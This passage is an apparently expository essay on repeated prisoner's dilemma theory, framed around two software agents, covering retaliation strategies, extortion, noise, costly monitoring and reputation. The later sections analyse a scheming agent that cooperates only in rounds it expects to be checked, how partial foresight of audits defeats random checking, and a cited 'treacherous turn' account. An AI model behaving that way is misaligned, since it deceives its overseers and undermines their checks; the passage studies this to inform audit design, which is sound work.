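Punishment also has to leave the defector worse off than cooperation would. If the retailer can call on another carrier at short notice, a junk delivery plan does it little harm. Suppose the alternative raises the forecasting agent's payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 2.5. Grim trigger then deters the forecasting agent only if δ is at least 2/2.5, or 0.8, instead of 1/2. If the alternative is as good as mutual cooperation, the routing agent cannot deter it at any δ. The freight company may not know that the other carrier exists.

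An agent's patience is just as hard to see. Both agents face the same chance of another week, but they need not care equally about next week's points. Axelrod combines these two considerations in a single discount parameter. If another week follows with probability 0.9 and the forecasting agent values next week's points at only 70% of this week's, its discount parameter δ is 0.63. Grim trigger would deter this agent from defecting, but its δ is slightly too low for tit-for-tat to do so, and it would defect every other week against a tit-for-tat player. An owner who needs quick results could easily produce such an agent.

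Axelrod's framework requires that each player's payoffs, including any concern for the other player, be ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. It makes few other assumptions. The two agents' payoffs need not be equal or even comparable, and the players need not be rational or choose deliberately, so the theory covers even bacteria.

### A partner that gains from the other's loss

Suppose the freight company secretly owns a shop that competes with the retailer. Its routing agent now gains when the retailer does badly. Say that it values its own points minus *s* times the forecasting agent's. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3*s* to it, defecting on a cooperator 5, mutual defection 1 − *s*, and cooperating with a defector −5*s*. For any positive *s*, defecting is still the better move in a single round. As long as *s* is below 1, the agent also still prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection,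 so it remains in a dilemma. But it needs a higher δ before retaliation deters it:

| *s* | Lowest δ at which grim trigger deters | Lowest δ at which tit-for-tat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | none | none |

At *s* = 1 the agent cares only about its lead. At δ = 0.9, cooperating throughout with a tit-for-tat player would give both players 30 points, a lead of zero. Defecting throughout gives the agent 14 points and its partner 9. The agent prefers this outcome because it finishes 5 points ahead, even though it gives up 16 points. Retaliation doesn't deter it, because mutual defection lowers both players' scores equally. Grim trigger is the harshest punishment the forecasting agent has, so no other strategy would deter it either.

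The trench truces fit this analysis. The generals wanted constant attrition, a goal closer to *s* = 1, and tried to break them up. The truces lasted because the men who decided when to shoot to kill cared more about surviving.

Milder spite is harder to detect. With *s* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the routing agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player indefinitely, exactly as a selfish agent would. If δ then drops to 0.8, perhaps because the retailer starts looking at other carriers, the selfish agent keeps cooperating and the spiteful one starts to defect. Cooperation at one value of δ is therefore weak evidence of cooperation at another. The forecasting agent has to choose whether to keep a larger margin above the thresholds than the standard payoffs require.

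### Win-stay, lose-shift, and the choice between partner and rival

Win-stay, lose-shift requires even less of an agent, which has to consult only its own last move and payoff. When two such players are cooperating and one defects, the defector gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. The punishment is a single round of mutual defection, in which both get 1, and then both switch back to cooperation.

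Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for one round, which is just too little to deter it under the standard payoffs. The defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in the next round, which may never come, so it comes out ahead on average at any δ below 1. At δ = 0.9, an agent that always defects against this strategy expects 31.1 points, while one that always cooperates expects 30. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 points instead of 3, the strategy would deter defection at any δ from 1/3 upward. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much the partner values cooperation, which is also hidden.

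Game theorists now sort many of these strategies into two classes, partners and rivals. A player with a partner strategy gets 3 a round against another player using the same strategy, and never lets an opponent average 3 or more unless it gets 3 itself. A player with a rival strategy never scores less than its opponent. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are partner strategies when δ is above their thresholds, and always-defect is a rival strategy. Always-cooperate is neither, because a defector averages 5 against it while its user gets 0.

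No strategy can be both a partner and a rival in an exchange that is expected to end. A partner can never defect first, because that would spoil cooperation with its own kind. A rival can never cooperate first, because the opponent might defect and the exchange might end there. An agent therefore has to choose between being open to cooperation and never scoring less than its opponent. Tit-for-tat can finish up to 5 points behind, while two rivals playing each other earn only 1 point each per round.

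### Extortion

The table of totals shows that once δ is at least 2/3, no strategy, however complex, scores more against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation would. A longer memory doesn't help either. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that in an endlessly repeated game, a short-memory player gets the same score against a long-memory opponent as it would against some short-memory one.

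Press and Dyson's main discovery was that some strategies with a memory of one round let a player fix a relation between the two average scores, whatever the opponent does. They call these zero-determinant strategies, after the step in the algebra that produces them. Some are extortionate because they guarantee that the player's gain above 1, the payoff from mutual defection, is a fixed multiple of its opponent's.

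One of their examples demands three times the opponent's surplus. After mutual cooperation, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13. After cooperating with a defector it does so with probability 1/2, after defecting on a cooperator with probability 7/26, and after mutual defection never. To see why this works, let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only the extortioner does, and *c* the share in which only the opponent does. Over a long exchange, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, so

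(2/13)*a* + (1/2)*b* = (7/26)*c*, or 4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*.

The extortioner's average surplus over 1 is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and the opponent's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Three times the opponent's surplus, minus the extortioner's, equals 4*a* + 13*b* − 7*c*, which is zero. The extortioner's surplus is therefore always three times the opponent's. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. If the opponent always defects, both average 1.

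Suppose the forecasting agent plays this strategy against a routing agent that adjusts its behaviour in small steps, keeping any change that raises its score. Each gain the routing agent makes gives the forecasting agent a gain three times as large. The routing agent's best policy is to cooperate fully, which earns it 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated learners of this kind against an extortion factor of 5. In every run the extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94, and the learner scored 1.59.

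Extortion works on an agent that adapts its strategy to its partner, but it fails against tit-for-tat, whose rule is fixed. Over a long exchange, tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average scores equal, so an extortioner can get three times its partner's surplus only if both surpluses are zero. The pair therefore ends up in mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, a factor-3 extortioner that opens with cooperation expects about 21.7 points against tit-for-tat, which gets about 19.0. Each would have earned 30 if both had always cooperated.

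A player that recognizes the extortion can also refuse to go along with it. It defects, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will reduce its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusal makes sense only if the extortioner can still change its strategy, rather than running a fixed program. The routing agent would therefore need to know whether its partner can adapt, which is a fact about the partner's decision procedure that an adaptable extortioner has reason to hide.

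People seem to resist extortion less when they know their opponent is a program and the game is long enough. In early experiments where participants didn't know they were playing a program, many resisted extortion even though this lowered their own payoffs, and generous programs earned more than extortionate ones. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result when the games were long enough and people were told that their opponent was a computer. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the players using it averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

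Extortion does much worse in an evolving population, because extortioners have to play each other. Two extortioners that each demand three times the other's surplus both end up with 1. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and these factor-3 extortioners, with very long exchanges, an extortioner averages 1 against everybody, while a tit-for-tat player averages 1 against extortioners and 3 against its own kind. Extortioners can still spread at the expense of always-cooperators until few are left to exploit, because an extortioner averages 3.73 against them, more than always-cooperators get from each other.

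Axelrod saw a similar decline in another exploitative strategy when he simulated future generations of the second tournament, with successful programs becoming more common. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that would defect first, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak entries. Then the weak entries began to disappear, and by the thousandth generation Harrington had disappeared too. In the enlarged tournaments of Knight and colleagues, zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking, and the one that came first was a generous version.

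*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners could survive if they could recognise each other and cooperate among themselves, but this advantage would be short-lived because their opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

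## Hidden actions, mistakes and the cost of checking

Retaliation works less well when an agent can't be sure what its partner did. The routing agent sees only how accurate each forecast was. Honest forecasts sometimes go wrong, and some junk forecasts are roughly right by luck.

### One mistake and its echoes

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, and each makes the opposite of its intended move in 1% of rounds. After the first mistake, the agents take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 2.5 points a round until another mistake ends the pattern. That second mistake is equally likely to be a cooperation, which restores mutual cooperation, or a defection, which leaves both agents defecting for 1 point each a round. In either case, the next mistake starts the alternation again.

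One of the two agents errs in about 2% of rounds, so each of these patterns lasts about 50 rounds. Over a very long exchange, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Halving the error rate makes each pattern last twice as long but doesn't change the share of rounds spent in each. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Errors lower the average score less in shorter exchanges, because players start by cooperating. With a 1% error rate, players average 2.90 points a round when exchanges last a mean of ten rounds, 2.53 at a hundred rounds and 2.29 at a thousand.

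Misreading a partner's move does the same damage as making the wrong move. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner that played strict tit-for-tat. Grim trigger does even worse than tit-for-tat because, as Baek and colleagues point out, any error leads to permanent defection. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from an error within two rounds, but under the standard payoffs it doesn't deter deliberate defection.

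An agent that knows it defected by mistake can end the cycle of retaliation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes strategies, studied by Robert Sugden, that atone for a mistaken defection by cooperating more afterwards. If the forecasting agent accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn, cooperation resumes in the next round. This doesn't help when the routing agent has misread an honest forecast, because the forecasting agent then sees an unprovoked defection and has nothing to atone for.

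### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability *q*, set as high as it can be without making defection pay. Molander worked out this limit for any prisoner's dilemma. With T, R, P and S as the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector, the limit is

*q* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

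The first term covers a partner that defects once and then cooperates. It gains 2 points, then loses 3 with probability 1 − *q*, so it comes out ahead unless *q* is at most 1/3. The second term covers a partner that always defects, which averages 1 + 4*q* a round and does better than cooperating if *q* is above 1/2. The lower limit applies, so generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints yields 1/3.)

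After a slip, two such players make only two retaliatory defections between them, on average, before one forgives. With a 1% error rate, they average 2.97 points a round over a very long game, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat.

Molander's limit assumes that the next round is practically certain. If it isn't, the retaliation may never come, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ), or 0.26 at δ = 0.9. The limit also depends on what the partner wants. If the partner values its own points minus half of the other agent's, the first term falls from 1/3 to 1/8. An agent that cannot see its partner's goals therefore doesn't know how much it can safely forgive.

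Forgiveness should also be hard to predict. Tit-for-two-tats always lets a single defection pass, so a partner can defect every second round and average 4 points a round while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) says generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem by forgiving at random. Tit-for-two-tats still does well against opponents that don't exploit it. In a tournament where every move had a 10% chance of being altered, it beat tit-for-tat, which came sixth of 21. Two versions of Downing, a program that estimates how responsive its opponent has been, also beat tit-for-tat, although Downing had done poorly in Axelrod's error-free tournaments.

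An agent with a longer memory can spread its retaliation over more rounds. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players that count their partner's defections over the previous *n* rounds. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up *c* so that its partner gains *b*. To deter defection, a player that counts defections must lower its probability of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*) for each one it remembers. Suppose providing a good forecast takes 1 point from the forecasting agent and gives the routing agent 4. With a one-round memory, the routing agent must withhold cooperation with probability 1/4 after a defection. With a five-round memory, it can impose the same expected penalty by withholding cooperation with probability 1/20 in each of the next five rounds.

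Tolerance makes sense only while errors are fairly rare. As the error rate approaches one half, a partner's moves stop depending on what the agent does, and the agent's best reply is to defect every time.

### Defections that nobody notices

A partner may also defect on purpose and hide it. Suppose the routing agent notices a junk forecast with probability *d*, never mistakes an honest forecast for junk, and defects forever once it has noticed one. Let *V* be the expected total for a forecasting agent that always defects. It gets 5 now. If another round follows, the routing agent has either noticed, which leaves 1 point a round, or not noticed, which leaves the forecasting agent where it started:

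*V* = 5 + δ[*d*/(1 − δ) + (1 − *d*)*V*].

Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Solving for *V* and comparing the two shows that cooperation is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, the routing agent has to notice only 11% of defections to make honest work the better choice for the forecasting agent. The forecasting agent can expect 30 points from honest work, compared with 37.6 from cheating if the routing agent notices 5% of defections and 24.3 if it notices 20%.

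Tit-for-tat needs much better detection, because its punishment lasts one round. A defection gains 2 points and costs 3 in the next round with probability *d*, so *d* must be at least 2/(3δ):

| δ | Lowest *d* at which grim trigger deters | Lowest *d* at which tit-for-tat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

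A partner gains as much from a defection that tit-for-tat misses as from one that it forgives, so its incentive to defect depends on the probability of retaliation, *d*(1 − *q*). At δ = 0.9 this probability must be at least 0.74. A routing agent that already misses a quarter of junk forecasts can therefore forgive almost none of the ones it catches.

False alarms weaken the case for using harsh punishment to make up for poor detection. Suppose the routing agent also mistakes 5% of honest forecasts for junk. Under grim trigger, two agents that never intend to defect can then expect 23.8 points each instead of 30, because a false alarm often ends their cooperation early.

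### Cover for a deceiver

When honest work sometimes looks like junk, an agent that forgives accidents will also let some cheating go unpunished. Suppose 5% of honest forecasts turn out badly, and the routing agent retaliates only if more than two forecasts in twenty are bad. An honest partner exceeds this limit 7.5% of the time. A partner that also sends junk on purpose in one week out of twenty, on average, stays within it 69% of the time.

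More data makes it easier to tell honest partners from cheats. If the limit is fifteen bad forecasts in two hundred, fewer than 5% of honest partners exceed it, and the same cheat stays within it only 17% of the time. But two hundred weekly forecasts take almost four years to collect, and the cheat keeps what it gains in the meantime.

A more careful cheat counts its bad forecasts and uses up the remaining tolerance, which was meant to protect unlucky partners. If the forecasting agent can see that none of its first eighteen forecasts went wrong, which happens to honest agents 40% of the time, it can send junk in weeks 19 and 20 without breaking the limit.

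Another approach is to make agents give up points to be forgiven for a defection. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* found that forgiveness can survive in an evolving population if apologies are sincere, which it tested by varying how many points an agent gives up when it apologizes. Under the standard payoffs, a defection gains 2 points, so a partner that must give up more than 2 to be forgiven gains nothing by passing off a deliberate defection as an accident, but an honest partner also loses points for its real accidents.

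### Shared records and private ones

Under public monitoring, both agents receive the same information about past moves, though it may be wrong. Under private monitoring, each agent receives its own information, which the other doesn't know.

Agents can cooperate fairly easily despite errors in a record they both see. Suppose they share a log that wrongly flags 5% of honest jobs and misses 5% of junk ones, and they agree that after any flag both will defect for two weeks and then start afresh. At δ = 0.9, neither gains by cheating, and each expects 27.1 points. Both know that some punishments follow false alarms, but they start and finish each punishment together, so they don't get caught in a cycle of retaliation.

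Now suppose each agent runs its own tests on the other's work and keeps the results to itself. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) explains why grim trigger then fails, however accurate the tests are. Suppose both agents are meant to cooperate in week 1, and the routing agent's test flags the forecast as junk. If the routing agent believes its partner is following the plan, it must conclude that the test was wrong. The partner has probably seen a good delivery plan and will cooperate again. Retaliating would probably start a permanent feud, so the routing agent ignores the flag. The forecasting agent can work this out in advance and send junk in week 1 without consequences, so the plan collapses.

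Hitoshi Matsushima turned this reasoning into a general theorem. If the two players' errors are independent, the players never randomise, and each player's moves depend only on its beliefs about what the other has seen and done, then every equilibrium just repeats an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players always defect.

Later folk theorems for private monitoring escape this result by dropping one of its conditions. Jehiel and Samuelson describe several routes:

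- If the signals are almost public, an agent that sees a bad result can be fairly sure that its partner has seen the same one, so they can punish nearly in step.
- If each agent has some chance of being an always-defector from the start, a bad signal is real evidence that the partner is one, and it becomes sensible to act on it.
- If each agent randomises so that the other always does equally well by cooperating or defecting, neither needs to guess what the other has seen. The first proofs of this kind needed almost perfect monitoring.
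- If the agents judge each other over long review periods, many weak signals can add up to a reliable one. Early versions required independent errors, so that an agent's own signals could not tell it partway through whether it would pass. A later proof covers correlated errors.

These theorems show that sufficiently patient players have equilibria with high levels of cooperation even when each sees only its own imperfect evidence. They don't show how two strangers would settle on the same equilibrium, and permanent defection is also an equilibrium. They also assume the payoffs are known. For example, to keep a partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting, an agent has to know exactly how much the partner gains from each, so hidden goals undermine this strategy.

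Jehiel and Samuelson propose a simpler basis for cooperation, in which agents predict a partner's behaviour from records of other pairs' games. An agent might sort past situations into those with no earlier defection and those with at least one. In a small example, players cooperated 5/8 of the time in the first group and 1/4 of the time in the second. The agent concludes that defecting would make its own partner less cooperative. This belief is mistaken, since the partner may not notice the defection, but it can be enough to sustain cooperation.

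### Paying to find out

An agent could often find out what its partner did, but checking would take resources. The routing agent, for example, might use computing time to rerun a forecast from the raw data. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) analyses games in which each player can give up some payoff after each round to learn exactly what the other did. Neither player can see whether the other has checked.

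Retaliation is hard to sustain when checks cost money. If the forecasting agent is certain to cooperate, the routing agent learns nothing new from a check, so it saves the money by not checking. But if the routing agent never checks, the forecasting agent has no reason to cooperate. Randomising between cooperating and defecting doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent that is always as willing to defect as to cooperate can defect without paying for a check.

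Miyagawa and colleagues proved a folk theorem for any cost of checking. In their equilibria, players check only periodically, so the average cost per round is small. The higher the cost, the more patient the players have to be. The proof also assumes that players get some free information, however noisy, about what others did.

*A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* (Hino, 2020) shows how players can cooperate even if they learn nothing useful without checking. After a first round that sorts out who is willing to cooperate, the players cooperate for certain but check at random. A player that skipped its last check defects in the next round. Neither player knows whether the other has checked, so each has a reason to check. The standard payoffs satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the players can get close to full cooperation if checking takes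 little enough from their payoffs. But the proof guarantees them 90% of the benefit of cooperation only if a check takes away less than about two trillionths of a point.

### Trust as a decision not to check

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models trust as a way to save the effort of checking. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to mistakes and other games. Both papers measure an agent's trust by how often it chooses not to check, which an observer can count without access to the agent's internal state.

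In the prisoner's dilemma they studied, defecting on a cooperator pays 2, mutual cooperation 1, mutual defection 0 and cooperating with a defector −1. An exchange usually lasts 50 rounds, and each check costs 0.25. The trusting strategy works like this:

1. It starts by playing tit-for-tat and pays to check its partner's move every round.
2. It keeps a score of the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections.
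3. Once the score reaches 3, it cooperates in every round and checks with a probability of only 0.25.
4. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the exchange.

Over 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat spends 12.5 points on checks and keeps 37.5. Two trusting agents each spend about 3.7 points and keep 46.3.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which this strategy competed with tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and a strategy that betrays trust by cooperating until the score reaches 3 and then defecting for good. The trusting strategy was the most common one for checking costs from 0 to about 0.3. At high checking costs, always-defect dominated, but adding the two trust-based strategies still raised overall cooperation, mainly because tit-for-tat does so badly at those costs.

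Trust also helps when agents make mistakes, since an agent that isn't checking doesn't retaliate against an accident. Perret and colleagues found the largest gain in cooperation at error rates of 2% to 3%, and some gain at rates up to 10%.

It can also do harm. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly and trusting agents rarely checked, the betrayers spread, and the population cooperated less than it would have with tit-for-tat as its only conditional strategy. In short exchanges with very high stakes, betrayers were by far the most common type. This may partly result from how the model represents copying, since larger payoffs also reduce the influence of chance on which strategies spread.

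In the 2020 model, a betrayer that meets a trusting agent gets about four profitable rounds before a check exposes it. It ends up with about 10 points, while a trusting agent in its place would have earned 46. By the model's payoff formulas, betrayal is profitable against a trusting agent only if that agent checks less than about one round in thirty. The model even gives the betrayer an advantage by assuming that it knows exactly when its partner begins to trust it.

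However, both papers fix the threshold and the rate of checking, and Perret and colleagues leave how these might evolve to future work. Among agents that check 25% of the time, one that checked 4% of the time would save about 2.5 points per exchange, as long as everyone cooperated. Owners who copy the highest-scoring agents would therefore favour less and less checking, until betrayal scored higher than cooperation. The same weakness lets always-cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players.

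### An agent that defects only when nobody checks

Perret and colleagues compare the betrayer to a scheming AI system, one that appears to share its developers' aims during training but pursues different aims once the developers stop watching closely. But their betrayer is fairly crude, because it can't tell which rounds its partner will check. It therefore defects in all of them and is eventually caught.

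Suppose a more capable agent always knows when a check is coming, and cooperates in those rounds but defects in the rest. Against the trusting strategy, it would collect about 85 points in 50 rounds, while its victim would finish at about −24. The victim would lose less, about 13.5 points, to an open defector. The checks protect the victim only in the rounds in which they happen, and because every check comes back clean, the victim keeps trusting the agent.

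The calculation also assumes that the victim never notices its own losses, which is hard to believe over dozens of rounds. A real routing agent would see that the retailer's forecasts were wrong more often than they should be, and could count bad results instead. That would limit how often the forecasting agent could cheat, but the routing agent would again have to tell cheating from bad luck.

A better defence is to wait until the partner has moved before deciding whether to check. Hino's model and that of Miyagawa and colleagues both use this order. The routing agent could store every forecast and later pick some at random to rerun, so that the forecasting agent must commit before anyone knows which forecasts will be tested. If the routing agent plays grim trigger and δ = 0.9, rerunning one forecast in nine would be enough to deter a selfish partner, provided the test is accurate.

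Even partial foresight weakens this protection considerably. Suppose the routing agent checks a share *p* of forecasts and the forecasting agent can recognise a share *k* of those checks in advance, perhaps because they tend to follow large orders. When it sees no warning, the chance of a check is

*p*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *pk*).

If the routing agent checks a quarter of forecasts and its partner recognises four checks in five, this chance is 6%, below the 11% needed for deterrence. The routing agent would have to check 38% of forecasts to restore deterrence. If the partner recognises every check, only checking every forecast will deter it.

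## Hidden goals and good conduct that ends

An agent can't be sure what its partner wants, even from a perfect record of past moves. This can stop two agents from cooperating when both would like to.

Suppose the forecasting agent dislikes betraying a cooperative partner as much as it dislikes losing 3 points. Like the retailer's fine, this lowers its payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2, so it does best by matching its partner's move. If it expects the routing agent to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. It therefore defects whenever *p* is below 1/2.

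Suppose the routing agent has the same dislike, but neither agent knows that the other has it. If each thinks that only 40% of agents have this dislike and that the rest always defect, both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3. Even believing that 60% of agents have it may not be enough. Each agent must also be at least 83% sure that a partner with the dislike will cooperate, so that the overall chance of cooperation reaches about 50% (0.6 × 0.83), and that partner has the same doubts.

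In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) use the term "best response altruists" for players who cooperate only when they expect the other player to cooperate. In a population that includes them, universal defection is always an equilibrium. If there are enough of them, there is also an equilibrium in which the altruists cooperate and selfish players defect. Both groups do better in the second equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it.

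Repetition gives mistrustful agents more chances to start cooperating, but they may not take them. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied players who are either patient enough to sustain cooperation or so impatient that they always defect. A patient player can reveal its type by cooperating, and a patient partner will then cooperate too. But whoever cooperates first loses a point if the partner defects that round, so each may wait for the other. Each round of waiting makes both less confident that the other is patient. If the routing agent is 60% sure that its partner is patient, and expects a patient partner to cooperate first with probability 0.3, one round of mutual defection lowers its confidence to 51%.

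In the equilibria that Harrington and Zhao analysed, there is always some chance that a patient player will try to cooperate, but that chance falls towards zero. Two patient players may never cooperate. In other equilibria, players reveal their patience at once, but Harrington and Zhao set these aside because they wanted to explain why cooperation is delayed.

### A selfish agent that imitates tit-for-tat

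Doubt about a partner can also create cooperation. When players know which round is the last, backward induction normally rules out any cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can restore it for most of the game.

Suppose both agents know how many weeks their exchange will last and can see every past move. Both also know that the routing agent is selfish, meaning that it tries to maximize its own total score. The routing agent assigns a small probability *q* to the forecasting agent being a program that can only play tit-for-tat, and otherwise expects it to be selfish too.

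The proof uses a scale on which mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. To put the standard payoffs on this scale, subtract 1 from each and divide by 2. Defecting on a cooperator then pays *a* = 2, and cooperating with a defector pays *b* = −0.5. The argument has five main steps:

1. If the forecasting agent ever makes a move that tit-for-tat wouldn't make, it reveals that it is selfish. Backward induction then applies, both agents defect until the end, and each gets 0 from the remaining rounds.
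2. If the routing agent has just defected, a selfish forecasting agent defects in reply. Tit-for-tat would do the same, and cooperating would give the forecasting agent away.
3. With *n* rounds left, the routing agent can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for good. This earns *n* against a real tit-for-tat player and at worst *b* against a selfish one. The routing agent can therefore expect at least *qn* + *b* if it cooperated in the previous round. If it defected, it must first sit through a round of retaliation, and can expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.
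4. A selfish forecasting agent can always choose to play tit-for-tat, which never finishes more than *a* − *b* behind its partner. The routing agent does at least as well against this imitation as it would in equilibrium, so the minimum in step 3 still applies to it. The forecasting agent can therefore expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.
5. Suppose the routing agent has just cooperated. If the forecasting agent defects now, it gets at most *a* and then nothing more. If it cooperates, it gets at least *b* now and at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* from the remaining rounds.

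Cooperating is therefore better whenever *q*(*n* − 2) + 4*b* − *a* is greater than *a*, which means

*n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

With *q* = 0.1, the right-hand side is (4 + 2 + 0.2)/0.1 = 62. A selfish forecasting agent is therefore certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. For the standard payoffs the formula simplifies to 6/*q* + 2, which gives 14 rounds when *q* is 0.5 and 602 when it is 0.01.

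This number doesn't depend on how long the exchange lasts. In an exchange of a thousand weeks with *q* = 0.1, the selfish agent imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 938 weeks. Kreps and colleagues also give a formula for the maximum number of rounds in which either agent defects, which is 330 for these payoffs, however long the exchange. If the agents reach an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, they both cooperate until at most 63 rounds remain.

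Kreps and colleagues point out that these limits are loose. When *q* is 0.7, for example, the formula doesn't determine what happens in the last ten rounds, but in one equilibrium both agents cooperate until the selfish forecasting agent defects in the second-last week. When *q* is smaller, play near the end becomes very complicated, and Kreps and colleagues don't fully describe it.

Imitating tit-for-tat works because it retaliates. As Cooper and colleagues note, an agent gains nothing by passing for an unconditional cooperator, because a selfish partner would defect on it.

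Kreps and colleagues assume that players start out unsure whether the other is committed to tit-for-tat. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* derives this doubt from an evolutionary model that includes rational players. Among software agents, the doubt could plausibly arise because some owners really do install tit-for-tat.

### Why a clean record may reveal little

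Game theorists call it pooling when agents of different types behave alike. In the thousand-week example, a selfish forecasting agent and a committed tit-for-tat player make the same moves for 938 weeks. If the routing agent thought in week 1 that there was a 10% chance its partner was committed, it should still think so in week 938.

Good conduct is evidence of good goals only if a selfish agent would probably have behaved worse. Let *r* be the probability that an agent is committed, and let *c* be the probability that a selfish agent would have cooperated this week. After seeing it cooperate, its partner should raise the estimate to

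*r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*).

Ten good weeks leave the estimate at 10% if *c* is 1, raise it to 24% if *c* is 0.9, and raise it to 99% if *c* is 0.5. To read a record correctly, the routing agent therefore has to know how tempted to defect a selfish partner would have been, which depends on that partner's goals and patience.

An agent's record of cooperation is better evidence of its goals near the end of the game, when selfish agents begin to defect with some probability. Cooper and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which trust starts low and rises quickly in these rounds, because each cooperative move makes it less likely that the agent is selfish. If a selfish agent happens to keep cooperating through these rounds, its partner trusts it most just before it defects.

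This kind of cooperation doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Suppose the routing agent knows that the forecasting agent is selfish, but the forecasting agent isn't sure that it knows. The forecasting agent plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive its partner. The routing agent acts as if the deception has worked, because it also benefits from mutual cooperation. Kreps and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen when the forecasting agent knows it has been found out, as long as the routing agent isn't sure that the forecasting agent knows. Only common knowledge of the selfishness brings back defection from the first round. Common knowledge means that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

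A scheming AI system could also behave just like well-meaning ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which such a system behaves well until people can no longer intervene, because revealing its goals earlier would lead the developers to modify it or shut it down. It compares this to *King Lear*, where two daughters profess devotion to their father only until he has given them his kingdom. An agent's record in one setting is also a poor guide to its conduct in another. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same language model could be perfectly honest in one game and break most of its promises in another.

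Noise puts some limit on pooling, in which agents with different goals behave alike. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) cites a result for games in which observers see imperfect public signals of a player's conduct. In these games, a player can't permanently keep a reputation for a strategy that wouldn't be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's goals. But the reputation may still last a very long time, and the result doesn't apply to good conduct that a selfish agent would choose anyway.

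### Doubt about what a partner enjoys

A program that can only play tit-for-tat is an unusual partner, because no set of payoffs for single rounds would explain its behaviour. It retaliates even in the last round, when retaliation can't influence anyone. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model, in which an agent may enjoy mutual cooperation more than defecting on a cooperator. The forecasting agent that dislikes betrayal has payoffs like these.

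If only one agent's payoffs are in doubt, both agents defect in every round. Suppose everyone knows that the routing agent is selfish, while the forecasting agent may enjoy cooperation. The routing agent will certainly defect in the last week, so the forecasting agent will defect then too, even if it enjoys mutual cooperation. By backward induction, both agents also defect in every earlier week.

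Doubt on both sides can support cooperation. Take an exchange of just two weeks, in which each agent believes with probability *r* that the other dislikes betrayal. Agents that dislike betrayal cooperate in week 1, and they cooperate again in week 2 if their partner did so in week 1. Suppose selfish agents also cooperate in week 1. A selfish agent that then defects in week 2 expects

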